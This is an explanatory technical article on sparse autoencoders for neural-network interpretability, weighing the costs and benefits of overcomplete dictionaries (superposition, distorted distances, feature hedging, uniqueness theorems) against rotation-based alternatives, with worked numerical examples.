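# The cost of overcomplete dictionaries in sparse autoencoders: distorted geometry, redundant features and the alternatives

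## Sparse autoencoders and overcomplete dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal vectors of a larger one. It rewrites each vector as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary, and researchers hope that people can name most of the entries. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the vectors have dimensions. Some researchers consider the extra entries the point of the method, while others think they do damage that a simple change of axes would avoid.

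### Embeddings and their coordinates

An embedding is the vector of d numbers by which a network represents an input at some layer. One common version of CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into a shared space, turns a photograph into 768 numbers. Text embedding models similarly turn a paragraph into a vector, and a search engine can then find related documents by looking for nearby vectors. It is much harder to tell what any single number stands for. A feature here means a property of the input that the network represents, such as "written in French", whether or not any method has found it. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* that a feature usually spreads over many coordinates, and that each coordinate takes part in many features.

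Part of the trouble is that the axes may be arbitrary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a thought experiment. If we multiply every word embedding by a random invertible matrix and undo the change in the weights that follow, the model computes exactly what it did before, but every coordinate means something different. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-dimensional example. Two features lie along the two axes of a plane, and rotating them by 45 degrees makes both coordinates respond to both features. The feature directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back restores the original coordinates.

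Some layers do have preferred axes, because an activation function acts on each of their coordinates separately. These coordinates are called neurons, and they mix features too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The superposition hypothesis explains such mixtures in another way: the network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not quite perpendicular. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. Because the directions are not quite perpendicular, a reading along one also picks up a little of every other feature present. This interference is low if most features are absent most of the time. Elhage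 and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all features were common, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. They say it is very unclear how far any of this applies to real networks.

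A neuron can also respond to several features without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and the neurons still responded to several features. Responding to more than one feature can lower the loss. In their calculation for a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, the prediction loss is about 0.7 if the neuron fires for two of the features and about 0.8 if it fires for only one.

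If features are mixed only because the axes are turned, a rotation (an orthogonal change of axes, which preserves lengths, distances and angles) can align each feature with its own axis. No rotation can do this for five features arranged as a pentagon in a plane, because there are more features than dimensions. The right remedy therefore depends on how much of the mixing in real embeddings comes from each cause.

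### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder consists of two layers. In the standard form, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the encoder and decoder are:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the embedding, x̂ its reconstruction, and z the code, a list of n numbers. Each of the n hidden units is a latent. E and D are matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Column i of D is the atom of latent i: the direction in embedding space that the latent adds to the reconstruction. All the atoms together form the dictionary. Training minimises this loss:

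‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₙ|)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to every latent value and so drives most of them to exactly zero; λ sets its weight. Very small latent values with very long atoms would give the same reconstruction with almost no penalty, so Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, multiply each latent value in the penalty by the length of its atom. Gao and colleagues replace the penalty with a top-k rule, under which the encoder keeps the k largest latent values and sets the others to zero. Their loss is the squared error alone.

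A small example illustrates both versions. The embedding has two dimensions, and the dictionary has three atoms of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). b is zero, and the input is x = (1.3, 1.5).

For the top-k version with k = 1, let the encoder score each latent by the dot product of x with its atom. The scores are 1.3, 1.5 and 1.98. Only the largest is kept, so the code is (0, 0, 1.98) and the reconstruction is 1.98 times the third atom, or (1.188, 1.584). The squared error is 0.0196, about half a percent of the squared length of x.

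The ReLU version needs a threshold to silence the first two latents. Suppose training has made each encoder row four times the corresponding atom and every entry of c equal to −6. Then the scores are −0.8, 0 and 1.92, the code is (0, 0, 1.92), and the squared error rises to 0.0232. With λ = 0.12 the penalty adds 0.2304, for a loss of 0.2536. As long as only the third latent is active, the loss at this λ is lowest at exactly 1.92, so the shortfall from the correct 1.98 comes from the penalty and not from the made-up weights. Gao and colleagues give this shrinkage as one reason to prefer the top-k rule.

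Three numbers describe an autoencoder of this kind. The expansion factor is n divided by d, here 1.5. The sparsity level, which papers write as k or L0, is the number of latents active on one input, or its average over many inputs. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared error over a dataset divided by the variance of the embeddings. It is 0 for perfect reconstruction and 1 for an autoencoder that always returns the mean embedding.

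A low FVU is trivial to achieve as k approaches d. It is also trivial at k = 1 if the dictionary is wide enough, since, as Gao and colleagues remark, an infinitely wide autoencoder can put an atom next to every possible embedding and reconstruct perfectly without finding any structure. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore treats recovering the right features as a separate question from reconstruction. For language models, recovery is the harder question because nobody has the true list of features to check against.

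### One set of coefficients or infinitely many

A basis of a d-dimensional space has d atoms, and every vector has exactly one set of coefficients in it. With only the first two atoms of the example, x is 1.3 of one plus 1.5 of the other and nothing else will do. A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more atoms than the embedding has dimensions, and then the coefficients are no longer unique. With the third atom added, the code (1.3 − 0.6t, 1.5 − 0.8t, t) reconstructs x exactly for any number t whatever. Three of these infinitely many codes contain a zero:

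| t | Exact code for x = (1.3, 1.5) | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.3, 1.5, 0) | 2.8 |
| 1.875 | (0.175, 0, 1.875) | 2.05 |
| 2.167 | (0, −0.233, 2.167) | 2.4 |

Sparsity determines which code is used. Among the exact codes, the L1 penalty favours the second row, which has the smallest sum of absolute values. If a small error is acceptable, one active latent is enough, as in the top-k calculation. Requiring nonnegative values rules out the third row.

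Bricken and colleagues describe the general task as inverting a "very rectangular matrix", which means working out a long list of latent values from a short embedding. This would be impossible if the list were not mostly zeros. Even then, solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. A sparse autoencoder instead computes the code in one pass with a fixed encoder matrix, and the result may not be the best code available. In the example, the exact code in the second row has a loss of 0.12 × 2.05 = 0.246, slightly below the 0.2536 that the ReLU encoder reached with the same dictionary.

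Bricken and colleagues accepted this because sparse autoencoders scale to very large datasets (theirs was trained on 8 billion embeddings) and because they worried that a stronger search procedure might find features that the network's own simple layers cannot access. The second reason is plausible, but it rests on an argument about what networks can compute, not on a measurement.

### From the visual cortex to language models

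The idea comes from neuroscience. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field trained a sparse code on natural images to account for the responses of simple cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), they studied codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions, so that the elements overlap and are no longer independent.

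Interpretability researchers turned to the method after the toy models of 2022. They reasoned that if a network stores more features than it has dimensions, a dictionary that lists them must be overcomplete. Two groups published results on language models in the autumn of 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) presented the method as a scalable way to separate features from superposition without labelled data. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms (expansion factors of 1 to 256) and closely studied one with 4,096 atoms.

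Dictionaries grew quickly in 2024. Templeton and colleagues trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, with about 1, 4 and 34 million atoms. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, an FVU of at most 0.35. At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on GPT-4. O'Neill and colleagues applied the method to text embeddings of more than 420,000 astronomy and computer science abstracts, using much smaller dictionaries of two to nine times the embedding dimension, with between 16 and 128 active latents.

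The researcher chooses each width n before training starts, so these widths are not counts of features. Gemma Scope is a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, and Shi and colleagues cite a caution from its release notes that many latents probably overlap and that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

### The charge against expansion

In *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (May 2026), Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues object that sparse autoencoders rely on expanding the representation, which "compromises the original geometry and introduces redundancy". Geometry here means the distances and angles between embeddings, which similarity search depends on. Redundancy means latents that repeat one another or split a single feature into pieces. They argue that much of the apparent entanglement in modern embeddings comes from badly aligned axes, not from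 a shortage of dimensions. Their alternative, CEDAR, rotates the axes and keeps the few largest coordinates.

A sparse autoencoder's code differs from the plain embedding in at least three ways: it is wider, most of its entries are zero, and none are negative. Each of these properties can occur without the others, and they have different effects, but the criticism as stated attributes both the distorted geometry and the redundant features to width.

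Having more atoms than dimensions does not by itself distort the geometry. For example, if three atoms of length 1 lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, and the code is the embedding's dot products with them, with no ReLU or top-k rule, then every distance between two codes is √1.5, or about 1.22, times the distance between the two embeddings, and all angles are preserved. The code is redundant, since it uses three numbers where two would be enough, but this redundancy is harmless.

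Sparsity discards information at any dictionary width, even when the dictionary is no wider than the input. If we keep only the larger of the two original coordinates of the input (1.3, 1.5), the squared error is 1.69. With the third atom available, it was 0.0196. The wider dictionary gives a smaller error here only because one of its atoms points in almost the same direction as the input. Whether the atoms of real dictionaries align this well with their inputs is an empirical question.

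Because a ReLU code cannot take negative values, it needs two atoms pointing in opposite directions to represent an input and its exact opposite, whereas a signed coordinate can represent both on one axis. Some of the width of a ReLU dictionary may therefore make up for the missing sign, which has nothing to do with superposition. Gao and colleagues report that applying a ReLU on top of their top-k rule leaves the training curves indistinguishable, since the k largest values are almost always positive anyway. That is weak evidence that sign does not matter, because the rule already passes over negative values by selecting the largest values instead of those largest in absolute size.

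CEDAR's rule selects coefficients by absolute size. When Kubaty and colleagues compare their 768 rotated axes with sparse autoencoders of 6,144 latents, an expansion factor of 8, they change the width, the sign of the code and the method of computing it all at once. With perpendicular axes, a dot product gives the best coefficients, so no error comes from the encoder. Lamsiyah and colleagues list geometry, the allocation of sparsity, the coverage of the training data and the encoder as separate places where a sparse autoencoder can fail, and recommend testing the suspected one with the other conditions matched. For width, that means varying n while keeping the sparsity level, the rule about signs, the training data and the method of computing the code fixed.

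## Why the code is made wider than the embedding

Researchers make the code wider than the embedding for several reasons, each of which can hold without the others. The network may store more features than it has dimensions, a nonnegative latent covers only half of an axis, and a wider dictionary can reconstruct embeddings with less error.

### Two lines or three lines in a plane

Suppose each embedding lies in a plane, on one of a few lines through the origin. The lines are equally common, embeddings fall on both sides of the origin, and their mean squared length is 1. The code may have one active entry, which for now can be negative.

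If there are two perpendicular lines, a rotation is enough. Rotating the axes from 45 degrees to the lines until they align with them reduces the mean squared error from 1/2 to zero, so a third atom could not reduce it further.

Now suppose the embeddings lie on three lines, 60 degrees apart. The embeddings on a line at angle θ from the nearest axis have a mean squared error of sin²θ. If one axis lies along one of the lines, each of the other two lines is 30 degrees from the other axis. Since sin²30° is 1/4, the mean squared error is (0 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3 = 1/6. Turning the axes by an angle φ of up to 15 degrees raises the error to (1.5 − cos 2φ)/3, and the error repeats every 30 degrees, so no other pair of perpendicular axes gives a lower error. With three atoms, one along each line, the error is zero.

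Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses perpendicular axes by variance, so it doesn't help here, where both datasets have the same variance in every direction. Shi and colleagues point out that PCA, factor analysis and conventional independent component analysis all return at most d directions, so none of them could find all three lines.

The third atom reduces the number of active entries needed from two to one, but it preserves no extra information. If the code may have two active entries, any pair of perpendicular axes in the plane reproduces the three-line data exactly. The three-atom code is easier to read only if the three lines correspond to three things worth naming.

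### The price of crowding

Three directions already crowd a plane, but high-dimensional spaces are much roomier. The Welch bound gives a floor for the coherence of a dictionary, which is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. For n atoms of length 1 in d dimensions, the coherence is at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

The dot products of all pairs of atoms form an n × n matrix. Its diagonal entries are all 1 and its rank is at most d, so its squared entries add up to at least n²/d. The diagonal contributes n to that sum. The other n(n − 1) entries therefore have a mean square of at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), and the largest of them in absolute value is at least the square root of that.

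For 6,144 atoms in 768 dimensions, the bound is about 0.034, or an angle of 88 degrees. It stays below 0.036 however many atoms there are. The largest cosine in a real dictionary can be far above this bound. Random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.036, but among the 19 million pairs formed by 6,144 of them, the largest cosine would be near 0.2.

Whether such small overlaps matter depends on how many features are present at once. Suppose 32 features are present at strength 1, and each overlaps the same absent feature by 0.034. If all the overlaps have the same sign, the dot product with the absent feature's direction has a magnitude of about 1.1, roughly what it would be if that feature were present at strength 1. If the signs are random, its magnitude is typically about 0.19.

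Shi and colleagues collect theoretical results on how large the embedding dimension must be for features to be recovered. For one linear map to recover every combination of k features, the dimension must grow nearly as fast as k², but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. For a procedure that searches for the sparsest code of each input, the dimension need only grow roughly in proportion to k. They give no comparable general figure for a linear map followed by a ReLU, as in the standard sparse autoencoder, because the required dimension depends on which features occur together.

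Three nonnegative features whose directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane can be recovered exactly when only one is present. Its dot products with the other two directions are negative, and the ReLU sets them to zero. When all three are present at equal strength, they cancel, and the embedding is the same as if none were present, so no encoder can tell the two cases apart. A network can therefore store many features with little error, provided that few of them occur together.

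### Two atoms for one signed axis

A ReLU latent covers only one direction of an axis, so a plain basis of 768 signed axes becomes a dictionary of 1,536 nonnegative latents. The three-line example likewise needs six atoms instead of three. The number of active latents does not rise, because at most one latent in each pair has to be active. An expansion factor of 8 may therefore include a factor of 2 that would be unnecessary if latents could be negative.

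It is not always clear whether such a pair stands for one property or two. Shi and colleagues consider a network that stores two features in opposite directions along a single dimension, so the embedding is one feature's value minus the other's. Each feature is either present or absent, independently of the other, and is present with probability p. Two ReLU latents, one for each sign, read both features correctly unless both are present. At p = 0.05, the latents account for about 95% of the variance of each feature, while no linear readout can account for more than half.

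By their definition, this is superposition, because two features share one dimension. But a single signed axis with a different label at each end carries the same information, so any comparison between the number of features and the number of dimensions can change by a factor of two depending on how features are counted.

### Width and reconstruction error

At a given sparsity level, widening a dictionary never raises the lowest error it can reach, because the wider dictionary can contain every atom of the narrower one and leave the rest unused. Training may not find that optimum, though, so how much width helps in practice has to be measured.

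For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues varied the width and the number of training steps while keeping the L1 penalty fixed. With the best combination of the two for each compute budget, the loss fell approximately as a power law in the budget, and the best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The loss includes the penalty, and the number of active latents was free to change, so the curve does not isolate the effect of width at equal sparsity. They also found that rarer concepts tended to need a wider dictionary before they had latents of their own, and that even the widest dictionary lacked latents for some concepts.

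Dictionaries vary greatly in width. A 2024 dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, but only about 12 million of them became active in a sample of ten million tokens. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses smaller dictionaries for whole-text embeddings. They have up to 131,072 atoms for embeddings of 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions, giving expansion factors of about 43 and 32.

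An autoencoder can reach a lower error with the wrong atoms than with the right ones. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built synthetic embeddings from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with 11 features present on average. They trained an autoencoder with 50 latents, one for each feature, but allowed only 5 to be active on average. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an autoencoder at the same sparsity whose atoms were exactly the true features. The trained autoencoder did better because each of its latents mixed several correlated features.

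A smaller test used five features, with two present on average. Training started from the true features but allowed 1.8 active latents instead of 2, and the atoms moved away from those features. The paper also proves that when the sparsity level is below the true one, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected squared error.

The damage in both tests came from a sparsity level that was too low. Superposition and expansion played no part, because there were more dimensions than features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think most sparse autoencoders in common use also have too low a sparsity level. If they are right, better reconstruction at equal sparsity is weak evidence that the extra atoms in a wide dictionary represent real features.

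### What happens with too few latents

A dictionary can also be too narrow. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied autoencoders with fewer latents than there are features. If the features are correlated, training mixes parts of the missing features into the existing latents, which they call feature hedging.

Their simplest model has a single latent and two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. In one version, a general feature is present in 25% of the inputs, and a specific feature is present in a fifth of those inputs and no others. Ideally the latent would represent only the general feature. After training, its atom also contained a component of the specific feature, about a quarter as large as that of the general one.

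A small calculation explains the quarter. Let the atom lean by an angle θ from the general feature towards the specific one, and let the reconstruction be the projection of the embedding onto the atom. The general feature occurs alone in 20% of the inputs, with a squared error of sin²θ, and together with the specific one in 5%, with a squared error of 1 − sin 2θ. The expected error is

0.2 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ)

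This is 0.050 when the atom points along the general feature. It falls to 0.038 at an angle of about 13 degrees, where the specific component is 0.24 times the general one. A stronger L1 penalty does not help, because the specific feature occurs only when the general one does, so mixing them does not make the latent active more often.

Other relationships between the two features gave different results:

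| Relationship between the features | What training did with one latent |
|---|---|
| Independent | The latent was correct, but the decoder's offset b absorbed the other feature at its average strength |
| Positively correlated | The latent mixed the features under a weak L1 penalty and was correct under a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | The latent contained a negative component of the other feature, whatever the penalty |

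With a second latent, training recovered both correlated features correctly. Hedging therefore depends on the number of latents relative to the number of features, not on the number of dimensions. It is a reason to use an overcomplete dictionary only if there are more features than dimensions. Otherwise, a dictionary as wide as the embedding, or twice as wide to allow for signs, has room for all the features.

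To look for hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. They added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training it alongside an unextended copy on the same 250 million tokens. Then they measured how far the old atoms had moved along the directions of the new ones, relative to their counterparts in the copy and beyond the movement expected along 64 random directions. If the old atoms had contained no other features, adding the new latents should not have moved them.

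The movement was much larger at widths of 4,096 and below than in wider dictionaries, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest width tested. Changing the sparsity level between about 5 and 200 had much less effect. In one case, a single latent added to a dictionary of 8,192 responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent whose atom lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that mainly serves to link style sheets.

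This is consistent with the idea that language models have more features than even the widest of these dictionaries has latents. It does not prove that idea, because the old atoms could also shift when new atoms fit any structure that the old ones had fitted badly, including curved structure. Chanin and colleagues note that widening the dictionary also worsens feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent covers.

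### When an overcomplete dictionary is unique

With more atoms than dimensions, an embedding has infinitely many codes, and one might suspect that the dictionary itself is just as arbitrary. Peng and colleagues prove that it need not be. Their main condition is the lower restricted isometry property. For a dictionary D with atoms of length 1, and codes with at most k active latents, it requires

‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

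for every list v of n numbers with at most 2k nonzero entries, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The limit is 2k because the difference between two codes with k active latents each has at most 2k nonzero entries. If both codes gave the same embedding, D would turn their difference into zero. The condition then forces the difference itself to be zero, so the two codes are the same.

Three atoms at 120 degrees to each other in a plane satisfy the condition for k = 1, with γ equal to √½, or about 0.71. They fail it for k = 2 because the three atoms sum to zero, so the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same embedding.

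Low coherence guarantees the property only for small k. If 6,144 atoms in 768 dimensions met the Welch bound exactly, their coherence alone would guarantee it for up to 15 active latents. The property can still hold for k well above the limit that coherence guarantees, and random directions usually have it if there are enough dimensions.

The uniqueness theorem assumes that the network really does build every embedding from M atoms, of which at most K are present at a time with nonnegative values, and that these atoms satisfy the condition. Every combination of K atoms must also occur, with values that vary freely enough. Suppose that another dictionary satisfies the condition and reproduces every embedding exactly. The theorem then has these consequences:

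- The other dictionary cannot manage with fewer than K active latents, however wide it is.
- If it has fewer than M atoms, it needs at least 2K active latents for some inputs.
- If it has M atoms and at most K active latents, it is the same dictionary, apart from the order of the atoms.

Peng and colleagues explain the pressure behind this with an analogy to vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree next to a sidewalk might save space by inventing the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree standing alone, that person would also need a word for the absence of a sidewalk. The vocabulary would then be as large as before, and the descriptions would be longer.

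The theorem does not cover dictionaries that have more than M atoms and use K or more active latents. It limits what a dictionary can omit but does not rule out the redundant atoms that critics of expansion complain about.

No real sparse autoencoder reconstructs embeddings exactly, and nobody knows M. A second theorem therefore covers dictionaries that are too narrow and only approximately right. It guarantees that such a dictionary recovers every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the n most common. The theorem requires that the sparsity level K is correct, which fits the findings of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, and that no feature is always accompanied by another. A further theorem covers some of the hierarchies that the last condition excludes.

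The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only as √n, where n is the dictionary's width. A dictionary 256 times wider is therefore guaranteed to recover only 16 times as many atoms. In simulations, a much larger share of the atoms was recoverable than the guarantee implies.

The theory predicts that dictionaries of different widths, or learned from different data, should share many atoms. Peng and colleagues tested this on embeddings of 90 million texts from two models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. They counted two atoms as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In the 4,096-atom dictionaries, 72.6% of the Gemini atoms and 69.4% of the Nemotron atoms had a match in every larger dictionary. When they matched latents by their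 values on the same texts, the shares were 59.7% and 66.4%.

They also trained dictionaries of 16,384 atoms on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the atoms matched from one collection to another, compared with at most 15%, and usually close to none, for PCA directions.

Chance matches at a cosine of 0.7 are practically impossible in thousands of dimensions, so the dictionaries must share some stable structure. The threshold is still lenient, since two atoms that just reach it are 46 degrees apart. The main experiments also increased k with width, from 32 in the narrowest dictionaries to 128 in the widest, but an additional set with k fixed at 128 reproduced the results.

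### Do embeddings hold more features than dimensions?

Kubaty and colleagues doubt that modern embeddings have too few dimensions, and they cite the results of their rotation method, CEDAR, as evidence. The usual reply is based on the number of concepts. Peng and colleagues, for instance, assume that features greatly outnumber dimensions, because embeddings have only thousands of dimensions and there are many more concepts than that.

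However, a concept does not need its own direction. If four of 768 axes are active at a time, there are about 14 billion possible combinations. A network could represent a particular bridge by combining features for bridges, a city and a colour. Rare concepts that have their own latents in a very wide dictionary may be combinations of this kind.

Being able to name more than d latents is not enough to justify a wider code either. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which found coherent patterns in the inputs with the highest values along random directions about as often as in those for trained neurons. They also cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

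Neurons that respond to several features don't prove superposition either. Besides the case that Bricken and colleagues found, Shi and colleagues discuss 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough room for every feature to have its own dimension. Random starting weights could still place several features on one neuron, and training could leave them there. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much of the mixing in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from random starting weights or rotated axes.

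The tests on embedding models provide better evidence, though not all of them bear on this question. In the Gemini dictionary with 4,096 atoms, 72.6% of the atoms persisted. That is about 2,970 atoms, slightly fewer than the embedding's 3,072 dimensions, so stability alone does not show that there are more features than dimensions.

The comparison between the two models is harder to explain unless the embeddings hold more features than they have dimensions. Peng and colleagues matched latents from the two 131,072-atom dictionaries by their values on the same texts. About 11,000 latents had a partner in the other model with a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 had one with a correlation of at least 0.5. Even if we halve 11,000 to allow for pairs of latents that point in opposite directions, the result is larger than the dimension of either embedding.

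One objection is that, because both models embedded the same texts, dense groups of similar texts could produce matching latents in both, even if neither model has a separate direction for each group. Peng and colleagues did find a difference from plain clustering. K-means clusters became smaller as their number rose, while wide dictionaries kept about as many broad latents as narrow ones. A sharper test would repeat the matching on embeddings built from fewer features than dimensions, where any surplus of matches would have to be an artefact.

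Even if the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which data vary around a typical point, is far below d, a code may need more than d atoms. In the three-line example, the embeddings around any point other than the origin vary along a single line, so their intrinsic dimension is 1. The plane has two dimensions, but a code with one active entry needs three atoms. More generally, an embedding that is a sum of k features varies locally in at most k directions, however many features the network has in total. We would therefore expect a low intrinsic dimension whether the embeddings combine a few active axes or a few active atoms of a very wide dictionary.

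If the embeddings as a whole lay close to a subspace with far fewer than d dimensions, that would be stronger evidence that the network is not short of dimensions, because it would appear to leave many unused. Even then, the remaining directions could still represent features, because a rare feature adds little variance even when the network represents it clearly.

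## What happens to distances, neighbours and lost detail

The claim that wide dictionaries distort geometry can mean two things. Distances between codes may differ from distances between embeddings, so that an input's nearest neighbours change. Or the reconstruction may differ from the embedding, in which case some detail is lost whichever distance measure is used. Either problem can occur without the other. An autoencoder can reconstruct every embedding perfectly from codes whose distances are badly wrong. If the dictionary's atoms are perpendicular and have length 1, distances between codes equal distances between reconstructions, even when the reconstructions are poor.

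### Distances between codes

Let v be the difference between the codes of two inputs. The offset b cancels when we subtract one reconstruction from the other, which leaves Dv. If dᵢ is atom i, the squared distance between the reconstructions is

‖Dv‖² = vᵀDᵀDv = Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢvⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ)

When all atoms have length 1, the terms with i = j add up to ‖v‖², the squared distance between the codes. The remaining terms contain the cosines between different atoms and are zero for every v only if all the atoms are perpendicular, which is impossible when n is greater than d. Every overcomplete dictionary therefore has some pairs of codes for which the plain distance is wrong, although the encoder may never produce those codes.

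For example, suppose two unit-length atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.98, and one input equals the first atom while another equals the second. The inputs are √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2 apart. Their codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1.41 apart, the same distance as if the atoms were perpendicular. A third input equal to half the first atom has the code (0.5, 0) and is 0.5 from the first input both before and after encoding. Encoding therefore changes the first input's nearest neighbour from the second input to the third.

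This dictionary has two atoms in a plane, so it is not overcomplete. The error arises because the atoms are nearly parallel and only one latent is active on each input. If the code were each input's dot products with both atoms, the two codes would be (1, 0.98) and (0.98, 1), which are 0.028 apart. With the same dictionary, the distance is about seven times too large for the sparse code and about seven times too small for the dot products.

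In an overcomplete dictionary, codes that are far apart can have the same reconstruction even when no two atoms are close to each other. For example, three atoms of equal length at 120 degrees to one another in a plane sum to zero, so the codes (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) have the same reconstruction although they are 1.73 apart. A good sparse encoder would never produce (1, 1, 1) here, however, because (0, 0, 0) gives the same reconstruction with no active latents.

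Small overlaps can also add up. Suppose two codes each have 32 active latents with a value of 1 and share none of them, so the cosine between the codes is 0. If all 64 atoms overlap one another by 0.034, the Welch bound for 6,144 atoms in 768 dimensions, the cosine between the reconstructions is about 0.53. If the overlaps have random signs, it is typically about 0.03. The harm therefore depends on whether the atoms of related features tend to overlap positively, as they would if the network placed related features close together.

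Anyone with the dictionary can avoid these errors by decoding the codes before comparing them, or by including the dot products between atoms in the distance. But search systems can save computation by comparing the codes without decoding them. *No More K-means* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds an index that lists the documents in which each latent is active, so a query is compared with a document only on the latents they share.

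### How sparse codes limit the damage

The uniqueness theorem assumes the lower restricted isometry property, which limits how far apart sparse codes can be relative to their reconstructions. If the property holds with constant γ, two codes with at most k active latents each are at most 1/γ times as far apart as their reconstructions. A matching upper limit on ‖Dv‖ prevents the codes from being too close together relative to their reconstructions.

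For the three atoms at 120 degrees and k = 1, the distance between codes is always between 0.82 and 1.41 times the distance between reconstructions. For the two nearly parallel atoms, this ratio can be as high as 7.07, as it is in the example. If 6,144 atoms in 768 dimensions met the Welch bound exactly, the distance between codes with eight active latents would be 0.81 to 1.43 times the distance between their reconstructions. Real dictionaries contain pairs of atoms with much larger cosines, so their worst-case distortion is greater.

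Guo and colleagues prove a similar bound for dot products, which many search systems use in place of distances. Let x and y be two embeddings of length at most B, each with a reconstruction error of length at most ε, and let z and w be their codes. Let δ measure how far the atoms active in either code are from being perpendicular. Then

|x · y − z · w| ≤ 2Bε + ε² + δ‖z‖‖w‖

The first two terms come from imperfect reconstruction and the last from overlapping atoms. For the nearly parallel atoms, ε is zero, δ is 0.98 and both codes have length 1. The dot product is 0.98 for the embeddings and 0 for the codes, so the difference equals the bound.

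Guo and colleagues describe these as sufficient conditions, and the bound is loose for realistic errors. For embeddings of length 1 and a squared error of 0.1, the reconstruction terms alone add up to 0.73. Dot products between such embeddings range only from −1 to 1, so the bound could not guarantee that rankings stay the same. They may still stay the same, because errors with different signs partly cancel.

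### Where the reconstruction loses detail

A wide code need not lose any detail. Suppose the encoder is a linear map E from d to n dimensions, with no ReLU or top-k rule. If n is at least d and the columns of E are linearly independent, then

x = (EᵀE)⁻¹Eᵀ(Ex)

so a fixed linear decoder recovers every embedding exactly. Adding a ReLU does not have to change this, because two opposite latents for each axis preserve the sign. Here the extra width prevents a loss that the ReLU would otherwise cause.

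The losses of real sparse autoencoders have other causes. The earlier example, with x = (1.3, 1.5) and the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), separates them:

| Code for x | Active latents | Squared error | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three dot products, with a linear inverse as decoder | 3 | 0 | None |
| Best code with one latent | 1 | 0.0196 | Sparsity |
| One latent, with the L1 penalty at λ = 0.12 | 1 | 0.0232 | Sparsity and shrinkage |
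| Best nonnegative code with two latents | 2 | 0 | None |
| The two largest dot products | 2 | 2.52 | Encoder |

In the last row, the two largest dot products are 1.98 and 1.5, so the encoder selects the third and second latents. These two could reproduce x exactly only if the second were negative, whereas the first and third can reproduce it with positive values. The encoder also computes the wrong values, because the two selected atoms overlap and it counts their common part twice. With the best values for these two latents, the error would have been only 0.0196.

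A trained encoder can do better than this because its rows need not equal the atoms. But it still selects latents for every input with a single matrix in one pass, with no step that tests whether another latent already explains part of the embedding. Overlapping atoms therefore make it harder for the encoder to find a good sparse code, even when one exists.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call the difference between an ideal sparse solver and the trained encoder the amortization gap. They prove that if the coherence is below 1/(2k − 1) and the reconstruction error is small, an ideal solver accurately represents embeddings in a k-dimensional subspace using the k atoms that span it. The theorem does not cover trained encoders, which may select different atoms.

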